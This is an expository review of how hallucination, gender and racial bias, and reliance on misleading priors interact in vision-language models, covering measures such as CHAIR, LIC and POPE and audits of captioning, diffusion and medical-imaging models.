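# How hallucination, social bias and robustness interact in vision-language models

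## The three problems and how each is measured

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input. Generative ones join an image encoder to a language model and write text, such as a caption or the answer to a question. These models have three well-known faults. They hallucinate, meaning they mention things that are not in the image. They show social bias, meaning their errors and wording differ systematically with the gender, skin tone or other group characteristics of the people shown. They are also not robust to misleading priors, so when an image shows an exception to the usual pattern, they tend to describe the usual pattern instead.

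Researchers have mostly studied hallucination, social bias and poor robustness separately, but one caption can show all three. *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) includes a photograph of a girl on a skateboard that a captioning model described as "a young boy riding a skateboard". The caption mentions a boy who isn't in the picture (hallucination), gets a girl's gender wrong (social bias), and fits the pattern of the training photographs, where skateboards mostly appeared with men (poor robustness). Whether these are one problem or several depends partly on how the models generate text and partly on what each test counts.

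### Writing a caption one word at a time

Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Decoding*, describe the common design. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, or visual tokens. A connector fits these to a large language model, which receives them in one sequence with the words of the prompt and then produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

$$y_t \sim p_\theta(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

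Here $v$ is the image, $x$ the prompt, $y_{<t}$ the text generated so far and $\theta$ the model's weights. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) describes the simplest scheme, in which the program adds the most probable token to the text and runs the model again until an end marker appears or the text reaches a maximum length. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) tested older captioning models for gender errors. Those models used a different kind of network but ran the same loop.

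*BTS* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of a model that has written "a plate with a knife and". If "fork" usually follows these words, the model may write "fork" whether or not the picture shows one. Nothing in the formula prevents this. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that visual tokens are part of the context, just like a prompt or any other conditioning information. Without them, the formula still gives a probability for every word. Those probabilities are the language prior, meaning what the model expects from text and training statistics alone.

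Bayes' rule shows where the prior enters. Rearranging the identity that Chen and colleagues use gives

$$p(y \mid v, x) = p(y \mid x) \times \frac{p(v \mid y, x)}{p(v \mid x)}$$

The probability of a word given the image is its prior probability times a factor for how well the image fits it. If the prior gives "fork" 0.6 and "spoon" 0.1, "spoon" becomes the likelier word only if the image favours it by more than six to one. This multiplication happens at every step, and it works as it should for words like "of" and "the", because the image contributes little to grammar. Each step also depends on the text so far, and Chen and colleagues report that this text gradually displaces the image's influence as a response grows longer.

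To estimate the prior, Shin runs the same model again without the image tokens, keeping the prompt and earlier words unchanged, and compares the two probabilities of the chosen word. This is convenient, but as Shin points out, the output without an image only stands in for an average over possible images. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) adds that a word's probability can rise and then fall as more of the image is added, so comparing only the two end points can mislead.

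The language prior is so strong because the underlying language model was trained on far more data, and more varied data, than the image data used to train the combined system. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) gives this imbalance as the reason these systems rely too heavily on memorised text patterns.

### What counts as each fault

The general definition of hallucination comes from research on text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines it as output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, and divides it into output that contradicts the source (intrinsic) and output that cannot be checked against it (extrinsic). For a caption, the source is the image. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes output that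 is unfaithful to the image from output that is wrong about the world, as when a model mistakes the Louvre pyramid for an Egyptian one. From here on, caption hallucination means a statement in a caption that the image does not support. Most often the statement names an absent object, but it can also concern a colour, a position or an event.

A statement can be unsupported by an image without being false. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) compares a human caption, "A girl is sitting at a table set with sandwiches and milk", with a machine-written one for the same photograph. The machine-written caption is a whole paragraph long and ends with a guess that the scene is "a family setting", which may be right but can't be confirmed from the photograph.

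In 2023, Hirota and colleagues named two directions of gender bias in captions. Context-to-gender bias is inferring a person's gender from the surroundings, as with the girl on the skateboard. Gender-to-context bias is choosing different words because of a person's gender. In their example, a model wrote that a man holding a banana was wearing a suit when he was not. In the training captions, the word "suit" goes with men 82% of the time. The invented suit is also a hallucination, but gender-to-context bias can occur in accurate captions too. Human annotators tend to write that women are "posing" where men are "standing", and a model can learn this habit even when both words are true.

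In "a young boy riding a skateboard", the gender word comes before "skateboard", so the preceding words can hardly have suggested it. The model must have recognized the skateboard in the image and guessed the gender from associations in its training data, overriding what the image showed of the person. Removing the image, as Shin does, would remove this expectation along with the evidence against it. The expectation of "fork" after "a knife and", by contrast, comes from the text. People call both expectations "priors", and the same arithmetic applies to both, but a method that finds or weakens one may leave the other unchanged.

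Robustness to misleading priors means giving the answer that the image supports when the prior favors a different one. In machine learning, "robustness" more often means coping with noise, such as a blurred or grainy photograph, with distribution shift, where the pictures in use differ overall from those in training, or with an attack, where somebody has altered the input to cause an error. The survey by Chen and colleagues lists distribution shift, attacks and hallucination as separate challenges. A prior can mislead a model without noise, distribution shift or an attack. The photograph of the girl may be sharp, unaltered and drawn from the same collection as the training pictures, but it is one of the rarer ones in that collection.

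Misperceiving the image is not the whole explanation either. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) examined only cases in which a model had correctly answered a series of questions about the visual evidence. All five models tested were still less accurate in their final answers when the prior was very strong.

### Three meanings of "bias"

These literatures use the word "bias" in different senses, often without a definition. Social bias is the difference between groups described above. Language bias is over-reliance on the language prior, whatever the topic. For example, *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) proposes to "debias" a model's scores so that common sentences don't score too high, a correction unrelated to gender.

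The remaining sense is a tendency to answer "yes". Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked early models whether particular objects were in a picture. The right answer was "no" half the time, but on the hardest set of questions LLaVA answered "yes" 99% of the time and MultiModal-GPT always did. Such a model will say there is a fork in a picture of a dinner table when there isn't, but it would say the same about a giraffe, so the error isn't evidence that it expects forks on dinner tables. Some later tests correct for this tendency. The MME benchmark, for instance, pairs a question whose answer is "yes" with one whose answer is "no", and one of its scores credits the model only for getting both right.

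### The measures

Most of the measures use MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object and five human-written captions per photograph.

**CHAIR** counts hallucinated objects in captions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, define it per object and per caption:

$$\text{CHAIR-i} = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR-s} = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

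The paper's example is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a picture without a bench. The caption mentions three objects (person, phone, bench) and one is absent, so CHAIR-i is 0.33 and CHAIR-s is 1. To identify the objects in a caption, a program makes each word singular and maps synonyms onto the 80 object names, so "player" becomes "person". It counts an object as present in the picture if either the labels or the human captions include it. Both sources are necessary because annotators leave some objects out of their captions and mention others that have no label, such as a coffee table they call a "table".

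This procedure misses gender errors, which matter for measuring bias. The 80 kinds of object include "person" but not "man" or "woman", so a caption whose only error is calling a woman a man contains no hallucinated object and gets a perfect score of zero. The banana-holder's suit is not counted either, because suits are not on the list.

**Gender error rate** covers the missing case. Burns and colleagues count a caption as wrong if it calls a woman a man or the reverse:

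$$\text{Error} = \frac{\text{women called men} + \text{men called women}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Four captions of women that read "woman", "man", "person" and "woman" give an error rate of 25%. Neutral words do not count as errors, on the reasonable view that "person" is the best word when the gender is not visible. A model can therefore lower its error rate by naming gender less often. The measure also misses bias when the guess is correct. If a model writes "man" because of a skateboard and the skateboarder is a man, context-to-gender bias influenced the caption but no error is counted. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their appendix.

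**Recall disparity** concerns what a caption leaves out. For each kind of object $j$, one takes the share of real instances that the captions mention, separately for pictures of men and of women, and averages the gap over all $m$ kinds:

$$\text{Disparity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \left| \text{Recall}_{\text{man},j} - \text{Recall}_{\text{woman},j} \right|$$

If captions mention 60% of the handbags in men's pictures and 40% of those in women's, handbags contribute 20 points to the average. This is the only measure here of omission. It uses the absolute value of each gap, so it gives the gap's size but not its direction.

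**LIC**, short for leakage for image captioning, measures how stereotyped the wording is. It comes from Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, and starts from the idea that in an unbiased set of captions nobody could tell men from women once the gender words were gone. So they mask those words, train a classifier on a model's captions to guess the gender of the person in the picture, and average its confidence over the captions, with a wrong guess counting as zero:

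$$\text{LIC}_M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{captions}} \text{confidence} \times \mathbb{1}[\text{guess is right}]$$

They train another classifier on human captions of the same images, after replacing any word that the model never uses, and get $\text{LIC}_D$ from it in the same way. Then

$$\text{LIC} = \text{LIC}_M - \text{LIC}_D$$

and a positive value means that the model's wording gives gender away more than people's wording does. On a scale of 100, pure guesswork comes to 25 (right half the time, with confidence of one half). The captioning model OSCAR scored 48.5 against 39.3 for the human captions, hence an LIC of 9.2. A typical giveaway was a masked caption about somebody in a white dress who is holding an umbrella, which the classifier took for a woman with high confidence.

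The classifier has no access to the image, so it treats a dress that the model invented the same as one that the woman was wearing. Only the comparison with human captions offsets the real dresses. The choice of classifier can also change the sign of the score. An older captioning model called NIC had an LIC of 3.7 with one text encoder, which indicates that it amplifies bias, and −0.8 with another, which indicates that it reduces bias. The models with the highest and lowest scores were the same under every encoder that Hirota and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the sign.

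**POPE** asks the model yes-or-no questions instead of having it write a caption. Li and colleagues took 500 MSCOCO pictures and asked six questions about each, such as "Is there a fork in the image?" Three questions are about objects in the picture and three are about absent ones. The absent objects are drawn at random, from the most frequent objects in the whole collection ("popular"), or from the objects that most often appear with those in the picture ("adversarial"). For a photograph of a plate and a knife but no fork, the fork question is adversarial. The usual version now covers three image collections, with 27,000 questions according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

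Comparing POPE's procedures is useful here because they vary the strength of the expectation while keeping the format constant. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 88.7% with random objects to 81.4% with popular ones and 74.4% with adversarial ones. Its answers about objects that were present hardly changed. Accuracy alone reveals little about a model that always answers "yes". Such a model gets 50% accuracy and an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 66.7%, which overstates its performance.

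### How a good guess fails a subgroup

Training tends to keep a model's reliance on priors, so better training may not remove it. A small calculation shows why.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs of skateboarders, 900 show men. This proportion is realistic, since skateboards in MSCOCO appear with men more than 90% of the time, according to Hirota and colleagues. In this example, the riders appear small or half turned away, and the visible cue (hair, build, clothes) indicates the right gender 75% of the time for both men and women.

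A model that follows the cue is right about 675 men and 75 women. A model that combines the cue with the prior correctly starts from odds of 9 to 1 that the rider is a man. A cue that points to a woman is three times as likely when the rider is a woman as when the rider is a man, so it reduces those odds to 3 to 1. This matches the counts, since the cue points to a woman in 300 photographs and 225 of those show men. The best guess is therefore "man", whatever the cue.

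| | Follows the cue | Combines cue and prior |
|---|---|---|
| Men right, of 900 | 675 | 900 |
| Women right, of 100 | 75 | 0 |
| All right, of 1,000 | 750 | 900 |

The inference of the model that uses the prior is sound, and it gets 150 more pictures right than the model that follows the cue, but it is wrong about every woman. Its gender error rate is 10%, against 25% for the other model, so it would rank higher on that measure. LIC would not separate the two if their captions differed only in the gender word, because the mask covers that word. The pictures are 90% men but the captions are 100% men, which researchers call bias amplification. Part of this comes from always choosing the most likely word. If the program drew words at random in proportion to their probability, the captions would be 90% men again, but about 80 of the 100 women would still be called men.

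A subgroup is a set of images or people that share an attribute or a combination of attributes, here women with skateboards. The best guess follows the cue only when the cue is right more than 90% of the time. In general, the cue's accuracy must exceed the prior probability of the more common group, so rarer subgroups need clearer images.

The numbers from the skateboarder example also apply to 1,000 images of tables laid with a plate and a knife, 900 of which also have a fork, if the image encoder correctly detects whether a fork is present 75% of the time. A model that follows its encoder is right 750 times and puts an absent fork into 25 captions. A model that adds the prior writes "fork" every time, so it is right 900 times and puts an absent fork into 100 captions. If nothing else in the captions is wrong, CHAIR-s rises from 2.5% to 10% even though accuracy improves. CHAIR does not count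 the 225 real forks that the first model left out. The second model's errors again all fall on one subgroup, the tables without forks. The only reason to call this case hallucination and the skateboarder case social bias is that people object when the subgroup is a group of people.

Models often hallucinate objects that commonly appear alongside those in the picture. Li and colleagues found that in pictures containing a dining table, between 56% and 66% of the objects hallucinated by each of four models were among the ten that most often accompany dining tables.

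The calculation assumes that the model weighs its prior correctly, and real models may not. A cue that is right 95% of the time gives odds of 19 to 1, so the model should follow it. A model that acts as if it counted the prior twice would start from odds of 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and would still write "man". The failures in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, where the models had read the evidence correctly, look more like this kind of overweighting. In that case, giving the image more weight would both raise accuracy and help the subgroup. When the prior is weighted correctly and the cue is weak, those two goals conflict as long as the model has to name a gender.

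The gain in average accuracy from following the cue also depends on the ratio of men to women in the pictures. With 500 men and 500 women, always writing "man" is right half the time, and following the cue is right three quarters of the time. Burns and colleagues tested an ordinary captioning model on a set with about three men to each woman and on a balanced set drawn from it. The gender error rate was 12.8% on the skewed set and 19.3% on the balanced one. If each gender's error rate was the same in both sets, the model got the gender wrong for about 32% of the women and 6% of the men.

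## Audits of generated captions

Auditors run a model on photographs that people have already annotated and count the mistakes in its captions. Two early audits, both from 2018, examined captions that mentioned absent objects and captions that gave people the wrong gender. In both papers, the same five researchers also tried to find out whether the mistakes came from the image or from the model's language habits.

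### Tracing errors in the early models

Rohrbach and colleagues found that between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions mentioned an object absent from the image, depending on the captioning model. For nearly every model, the most common absent object was a dining table, which often appeared after the words "sitting" or "top". Better scores on the usual quality measures did not always come with fewer absent objects. Training a model called TopDown directly for similarity to human captions raised its similarity score, but the share of its captions that mentioned an absent object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

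"Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" traced mistakes in captions by comparing each wrong word with the predictions of two simpler models. One predicted objects from the image alone. The other had learned from MSCOCO captions to predict each word from only the words before it. For example, the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" was written for a picture without a fork. The image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language-only model's first choice for the last word was "fork". A wrong word's agreement with the image-only model was the probability that model gave it. Its agreement with the language-only model was one divided by its rank among that model's predictions, so a first choice scored 1 and a third choice 1/3.

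*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* also tested versions of TopDown with progressively fewer components. The complete model named an absent object in 10.8% of captions, and the most reduced versions did so in about a quarter. The more a version hallucinated, the more its errors resembled those of a language-only model and the less they resembled those of an image-only model. The errors of a single model also shifted from language-like to image-like during training. This fits the idea that the language prior determines more of the words when the image contributes less.

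The models also hallucinated more when they could not rely on familiar combinations of objects. In one split of MSCOCO, no pair of objects in the test captions occurs in the training captions. With this split, TopDown's hallucination rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3%, and a simpler model's rose from 15.4% to 21.3%.

Errors that come from the image and errors that come from language are harder to separate than these comparisons suggest. An image-only model trained on the same photographs can also learn that forks often appear with tables, so an "image-like" error may still reflect an expectation, triggered by a visible table rather than a word. Rohrbach and colleagues themselves noticed reports of absent laptops in pictures of cats and absent chairs in pictures of dogs.

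The same difficulty affects a later estimate for newer models. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) attributes 80% of the changes in object hallucination to "visual bias" and only 8.6% to the language prior. In one of its examples, a model reported a television while attending to a microwave with a similar glass panel. The 80% comes from a test with enough noise to remove most of the visual information. A fifth of the hallucinated objects were stable despite the noise, and 43% of those also survived the paper's method for suppressing hallucinations, which gives the 8.6%. But if a model hallucinated a fork because it saw a table, noise that hid the table would remove the fork too, and the test would count the error as visual. The 80% is therefore better read as an upper limit on misperception, and part of the disagreement with Rohrbach and colleagues is about whether expectations triggered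 by the image count as visual bias or as part of the language prior.

### Gender errors, then and now

Burns and colleagues found that an ordinary captioning model labeled 34% of women as men and 4% of men as women. It used a neutral word such as "person" for about a fifth of each group.

One study tested which parts of a photograph a captioning model relied on when it wrote "man" or "woman". The researchers divided each photograph into a ten-by-ten grid, blanked one square at a time and noted which square lowered the probability of the gendered word most. If the model was judging by the person, that square should lie on the person. It did in 43% of cases, against 21% for a randomly chosen point. When the model relied on something else, umbrellas, benches and suitcases mattered more often for women, and trucks, couches and pizzas for men. In another test, the researchers covered the people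 completely, and the model still used gendered words, writing male ones more than three times as often as female ones.

Their results for particular objects show both a general bias towards men and a specific gender association for each object. Photographs with kitchens contained 0.95 women per man, although men outnumbered women three to one overall. The model's captions for kitchen scenes had only 0.59 women per man, so the general bias outweighed any association of kitchens with women. With umbrellas, the association with women was stronger than the general bias. Among captions that mentioned a person with an umbrella, 64% of the model's used a female word, compared with 40% of those by human annotators.

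This may explain why the error rate stayed at 12.8% when Burns and colleagues trained the model on equal numbers of men and women. The combinations of gender and context were still unbalanced. Their training method, Equalizer, did better, cutting the error rate for women to 13%, partly by making the model write "person" more often.

Captions of skateboard pictures had a gender error rate of under 3%, but nearly all of those pictures show men, so the rate is weak evidence about errors on women.

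The labels also make models look more accurate than they are. Burns and colleagues counted a photograph as showing a man if at least one human caption said "man" and none said "woman". *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (Bhargava, 2019) found that human annotators guess gender too. For a motorcyclist whose gender is not visible, three of five wrote "man" and two wrote "person". The rule labels this photograph as showing a man, so a model that guesses "man" from the motorcycle is scored as correct. For a woman in a wetsuit with a surfboard, two of the five annotators wrote "man". The test excludes that photograph because its captions disagree, although models are likely to make mistakes on photographs like it.

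The gender gap on photographs like these has since almost closed. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, had six newer models caption 2,130 MSCOCO photographs that each showed one person, half of them men. The error rate for men minus the error rate for women ranged from −1.7 to +0.2 percentage points, compared with −30 for the 2018 model.

The gap returns when the model has to choose between gendered pronouns. Xiang and colleagues also gave the models pictures of two people at work and a sentence such as "The doctor and", then compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. The differences ranged from −45 to +36 points. Phi-3.5-vision had almost no gap in its captions (−0.1) but scored +36 on this test, meaning it made many more errors on men. A caption can use "person", which counts as correct, while the pronoun test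 allows no neutral answer. The pictures in the pronoun test are also harder because they show two people instead of one, so the forced choice may not explain the whole difference.

### Invented objects as possible stereotypes

If a caption says a Black man is holding a gun when he is not, the error is a hallucination and very probably a stereotype. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) based an audit on this idea in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*. They ran VinVL, then a leading captioning system, on 17,360 MSCOCO photographs and looked for words that the picture did not justify. Some describe things no photograph can show, such as a person's occupation. Others are more specific than the evidence allows, and the rest name things that are absent from the picture.

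Wang and colleagues flagged 65% of the captions, and 68% of the flagged cases involved absent things. They call the 65% figure an "overinclusive, upper bound", so it is not the share of captions that were stereotyped. Some of the flags are plainly artefacts. Their word database treats "street" as a kind of road, so a caption that says "street" where the label says "road" counts as too specific. Human labels also leave things out, so a caption can be flagged for mentioning something that is in the image.

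To find the cases worth reading, they kept only words that go together with a social group more than chance would predict:

$$\max_{\text{group}} \left[ P(\text{group}, \text{word}) - P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{word}) \right] > 0.005$$

Suppose half the people are women, 4% of captions contain "baby", and three quarters of those captions are about women. Then the first term is 0.03, the product is 0.02, and the difference of 0.01 passes the threshold. If "apple" is equally common but evenly divided between men and women, its difference is zero, so the word is removed from the list even when the system has invented the apple. The remaining words are then ranked by how often the system adds them wrongly, and a person has to read and judge the cases.

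A stereotype can also affect which of the objects in a picture a caption mentions. Wang and colleagues tested this with a statistical model for each of the 500 most common kinds of object, controlling for the size and position of everything in the picture. When a tie was present, VinVL mentioned it less often if the main person was a woman, and when a dress was present, it mentioned it less often if the main person was a man. Some of those dresses belonged to women in the background, so leaving them out was reasonable. The analysis found a gender difference for 23 kinds of object and a skin tone difference for 20. However, with 95% intervals, 500 comparisons would produce about 25 such differences by chance, so a difference for any single object is only a lead to follow up.

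The audit's most reusable idea is to measure a harm at several stages: human labels, labels from the system's vision component, human captions and the finished machine captions. One harm it measured this way was captions failing to mention people. Machine captions left out people with darker skin 1.1 percentage points more often than people with lighter skin. The difference was 0.2 points for the vision component's labels and 0.03 points for human captions. This pattern would suggest that the difference comes from the captioning system rather than its human-written examples, but the margin of error on the 1.1-point figure was 1.6 points, so there may be no real difference.

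### Both faults in the same captions

In *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, Hirota and colleagues measured hallucination and gender bias on the same captions. Their subject was caption enrichment, the practice of having a large language model write fuller descriptions to serve as training material. They compared four sets of captions for the MSCOCO training photographs:

- the original human captions, about 11 tokens long;
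- ShareGPT4V, for which OpenAI's GPT-4 Vision writes a long paragraph about each picture;
- FuseCap, for which ChatGPT merges the original caption with the output of object detectors and other vision tools;
- CapsFusion, for which ChatGPT merges the original caption with one from the captioning model BLIP.

They then trained a copy of BLIP on each of the four sets and measured the captions each copy wrote for new photographs. In the results below, recall is the share of objects in a picture that its caption mentions, and every measure except length is on a scale of 100.

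| Captions | Length | Recall | Gender error | LIC | Recall disparity | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training sets** | | | | | | | |
| Human (COCO) | 11.3 | 42.6 | 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 44.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 59.4 | 3.2 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 4.0 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 61.7 | 2.5 | 17.4 | 24.9 | 20.7 | 5.7 |
| **BLIP trained on each** | | | | | | | |
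| Human (COCO) | 10.9 | 45.7 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| CapsFusion | 15.3 | 48.0 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| FuseCap | 42.0 | 56.9 | 4.8 | 17.3 | 16.3 | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 153.8 | 56.3 | 3.4 | 14.3 | 30.5 | 21.5 | 6.9 |

Hirota and colleagues conclude that more descriptive captions contain more gender bias and hallucination, and that models trained on them amplify both. The ShareGPT4V captions look much worse than the human ones, with an LIC of 17.4 against 0, a CHAIR-s of 20.7 against 0 and a recall disparity of 24.9 against 7.0.

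However, the human captions' zeros are misleading because these measures use the human captions as their reference. CHAIR counts an object as present if a human caption mentions it, so human captions cannot contain hallucinations by this measure. LIC is the difference from human captions, so their score is zero by definition. The gender labels also come from the human captions. Of the bias and hallucination measures in the upper half of the table, only recall disparity allows a fair comparison with the human set.

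The lower half is better evidence because all four sets there are machine-generated. Training on ShareGPT4V instead of human captions raises CHAIR-s from 4.7 to 21.5, CHAIR-i from 3.1 to 6.9, LIC from 5.5 to 14.3 and recall disparity from 7.8 to 30.5. Gender error rises only slightly, from 3.1 to 3.4. So even without the artificial zeros, enrichment is associated with more hallucination and more of two kinds of gender bias.

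Part of the rise in CHAIR-s is due to length, since a caption that mentions more objects has more chances to include a wrong one. But CHAIR-i, which is a rate per object mentioned, more than doubles, so length cannot explain the whole rise. The two effects can be roughly separated by assuming that errors are independent of each other. Under that assumption, the two scores of the ShareGPT4V-trained model imply about 3.4 objects per caption. With that many objects but the 3.1% error rate of the model trained on human captions, CHAIR-s would be about 10. Roughly a third of the nearly 17-point rise therefore comes from more mentions and the rest from a higher error rate per mention. The independence assumption is doubtful, because one invented object can lead to another, as when Rohrbach and colleagues saw an invented cat lead to an invented chair.

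The error rate per mention can also be higher in long captions without the model relying more heavily on priors. Short captions name the most obvious things, while longer ones add objects that are small, half hidden or in the background, where any model would make more mistakes.

LIC has a similar problem, because accurate details of hair and clothes raise it as much as stereotypes do unless the human captions contain them too. The 11-token human captions rarely describe hair. FuseCap's captions often do, and one describes a person's hair, glasses, teeth, collar and tie. Among the four trained models, the one trained on FuseCap has the highest LIC, although its captions are only about a quarter as long as those of the model trained on ShareGPT4V. Some of its LIC may therefore come from details of appearance, which would count as bias only if they were false or if the captions included them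 more for some groups than for others.

To support the link with descriptiveness, Hirota and colleagues fit straight lines to LIC and CHAIR-s against recall. The fits look close, with R² of 0.99 for LIC and 0.80 for CHAIR-s in the training sets, and 0.97 and 0.76 for the trained models. But each line is fitted to only four points. If there were no real relation and the errors were normally distributed, the correlation across four points would be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. An R² of 0.80 is a correlation of 0.89, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong, positive or negative, 11% of the time. Chance would much less often produce fits as close as those for LIC. Even so, the points form two clusters, with the human captions and CapsFusion at low recall and FuseCap and ShareGPT4V at high recall. FuseCap and ShareGPT4V also differ from the human captions in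 many ways besides recall.

The measures also diverge in places. ShareGPT4V and FuseCap mention almost the same share of objects, but their recall disparities are 24.9 and 9.9. FuseCap has the worst gender errors in both halves of the table, while ShareGPT4V has the most hallucination. If all these problems had a single cause, the rankings should agree more closely.

Surprisingly, ShareGPT4V captions mention handbags much more often for men than for women, while human captions mention them about equally often for both. A man's handbag may seem more worth mentioning because it is unexpected, which would be the reverse of filling in an expected object.

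Some errors in the enriched captions are both hallucinations and examples of gender bias, and the measures do not detect them. FuseCap added "a smiling man in black glasses and red hair" to the caption for a photograph of a woman eating dinner. CapsFusion added a little girl with a sandwich to the caption for a picture of a boy at a counter. Each picture contains a person, so neither addition raises the CHAIR score.

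Hirota and colleagues report that training on enriched captions amplified gender bias by 30.9% and hallucination by 59.5% on average. In percentage points, hallucination (CHAIR-s) rose most for the model trained on plain human captions (4.7) and least for the one trained on ShareGPT4V (0.8), whose gender bias (LIC) fell. These increases are hard to compare because human captions score zero on CHAIR-s by construction.

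The captions themselves are dated. In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), people checked more than 100,000 machine-written sentences against their images. They found errors in 26.6% of the sentences from a ShareGPT captioner and 6.5% of those from OpenAI's GPT-5. Both wrote detailed descriptions, so the level of detail alone does not determine the error rate. For many of the models, the most common errors concerned attributes such as colour and texture, which CHAIR does not count.

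### An audit of diffusion models

All the models discussed so far write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, using the words on both sides. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) tested six diffusion vision-language models and several ordinary ones for hallucination and demographic bias.

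In the hallucination test, the models described 500 MSCOCO photographs. The diffusion model Dream-VL had the lowest CHAIR-i, 11.7%, slightly better than the best left-to-right model, InternVL2.5, at 12.6%. Caption length did not explain the differences between models. MMaDA-MixCoT wrote the shortest captions, averaging 64 words, but had the highest CHAIR-s of the diffusion models, 39%. Rohrbach and colleagues also found no obvious relation between average caption length and hallucination across their models. Length may still affect hallucination within a single model, which is closer to what Hirota and colleagues varied by retraining BLIP.

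Writing order had little effect on how often the models invented objects. Atabuzzaman and Thomas made two of the diffusion models write from left to right without retraining them. For Dimple, the share of captions with language errors fell from 13.8% to 2.0%, but CHAIR-i fell only from 19.6% to 16.2%. For LaViDa-LLaDA, CHAIR-i fell from 18.4% to 17.5%. In two models that use 128 steps, invented objects tended to settle 22 to 26 steps later than real ones, and with lower confidence.

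In the demographic bias test, the models had to name the gender and racial group of about 2,000 faces from FairFace, a collection of photographs labelled by gender and seven racial groups. When the picture showed only the face, MMaDA-MixCoT got every Latino Hispanic and Southeast Asian face wrong, although all its answers were valid group names. LaViDa-Dream classified most faces from these two groups as East Asian, whereas LaViDa-LLaDA favoured Indian and White. FairFace's labels record how annotators perceived people, and some of the groups overlap in appearance, but this can't explain all the errors, because a fault in the labels would have pushed both LaViDa models the same way.

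For five of the models, hallucination and racial accuracy line up fairly well:

| Model | Writing method | CHAIR-i (%) | Race correct, wider crop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-VL | Diffusion | 11.7 | 68 |
| InternVL2.5 | Left to right | 12.6 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Left to right | 14.0 | 68 |
| LaViDa-LLaDA | Diffusion | 18.4 | 51 |
| MMaDA-MixCoT | Diffusion | 19.8 | 23 |

A generally weak model would do badly on both tests, so this agreement is poor evidence of a common cause. The gender results fit a common cause less well. LaViDa-LLaDA and MMaDA-MixCoT have similar hallucination rates, but on tightly cropped faces LaViDa-LLaDA was 10 points more accurate for women and MMaDA-MixCoT was 23 points more accurate for men. The audit also measures the two faults on different photographs and with different tasks. Its results can rank models on each fault, but they don't show whether the same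 pictures produce both hallucinations and biased answers.

Context had the opposite effect from the one Burns and colleagues found. With a wider crop that included some background, MMaDA-MixCoT's gender gap fell to 0.1 points and LaViDa-LLaDA's to under 4. The wider crop also showed more of the person's hair and clothes, so the models may have had better evidence rather than made better guesses.

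### Whether hallucination depends on who is pictured

A direct test of the link would compare hallucination rates between groups, for example the CHAIR score for pictures of women with the score for pictures of men. MSCOCO already has gender and skin-tone labels for many photographs, and Hirota and colleagues had both CHAIR scores and gender labels for the same images. Yet very little published work, even from 2025 and 2026, breaks down hallucination rates in ordinary photographs by the gender, skin tone or region of the people shown.

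*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) examined machine-written captions of people in a large collection of web images. Captions of men contained crime-related words nearly three times as often as captions of women. Such words were rare, though, and some were harmless or came from text visible in the image. The difference in frequency does not show whether these words were wrong more often for men.

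Medical imaging offers more data because hospital records contain both a doctor's report and the patient's sex, age and race. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays and found errors in 62% to 82% of outputs, counting omissions as well as inventions. The models most often invented common findings, such as lung opacity and fluid around the lungs, and most often missed rare ones, including 75% of fractures.

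Habits like these could harm groups unequally even if the model had no information about the patient. For example, a model might report an enlarged heart in 30% of patients regardless of the image. In a group where 40% have the condition, 18% of patients would get a false report and 28% a missed diagnosis. In a group where 10% have it, 27% would get a false report and 7% a missed diagnosis. Which group is harmed more depends on which error is counted.

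There is some evidence that hallucination can make generated reports more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation* (2025) found that generated radiology reports scored better on clinical findings when the patient had more diseases (a correlation of 0.26), because the model tended to mention diseases whether or not the patient had any. Because disease rates differ between demographic groups, report quality also differed. The number of training cases from each group also affected quality.

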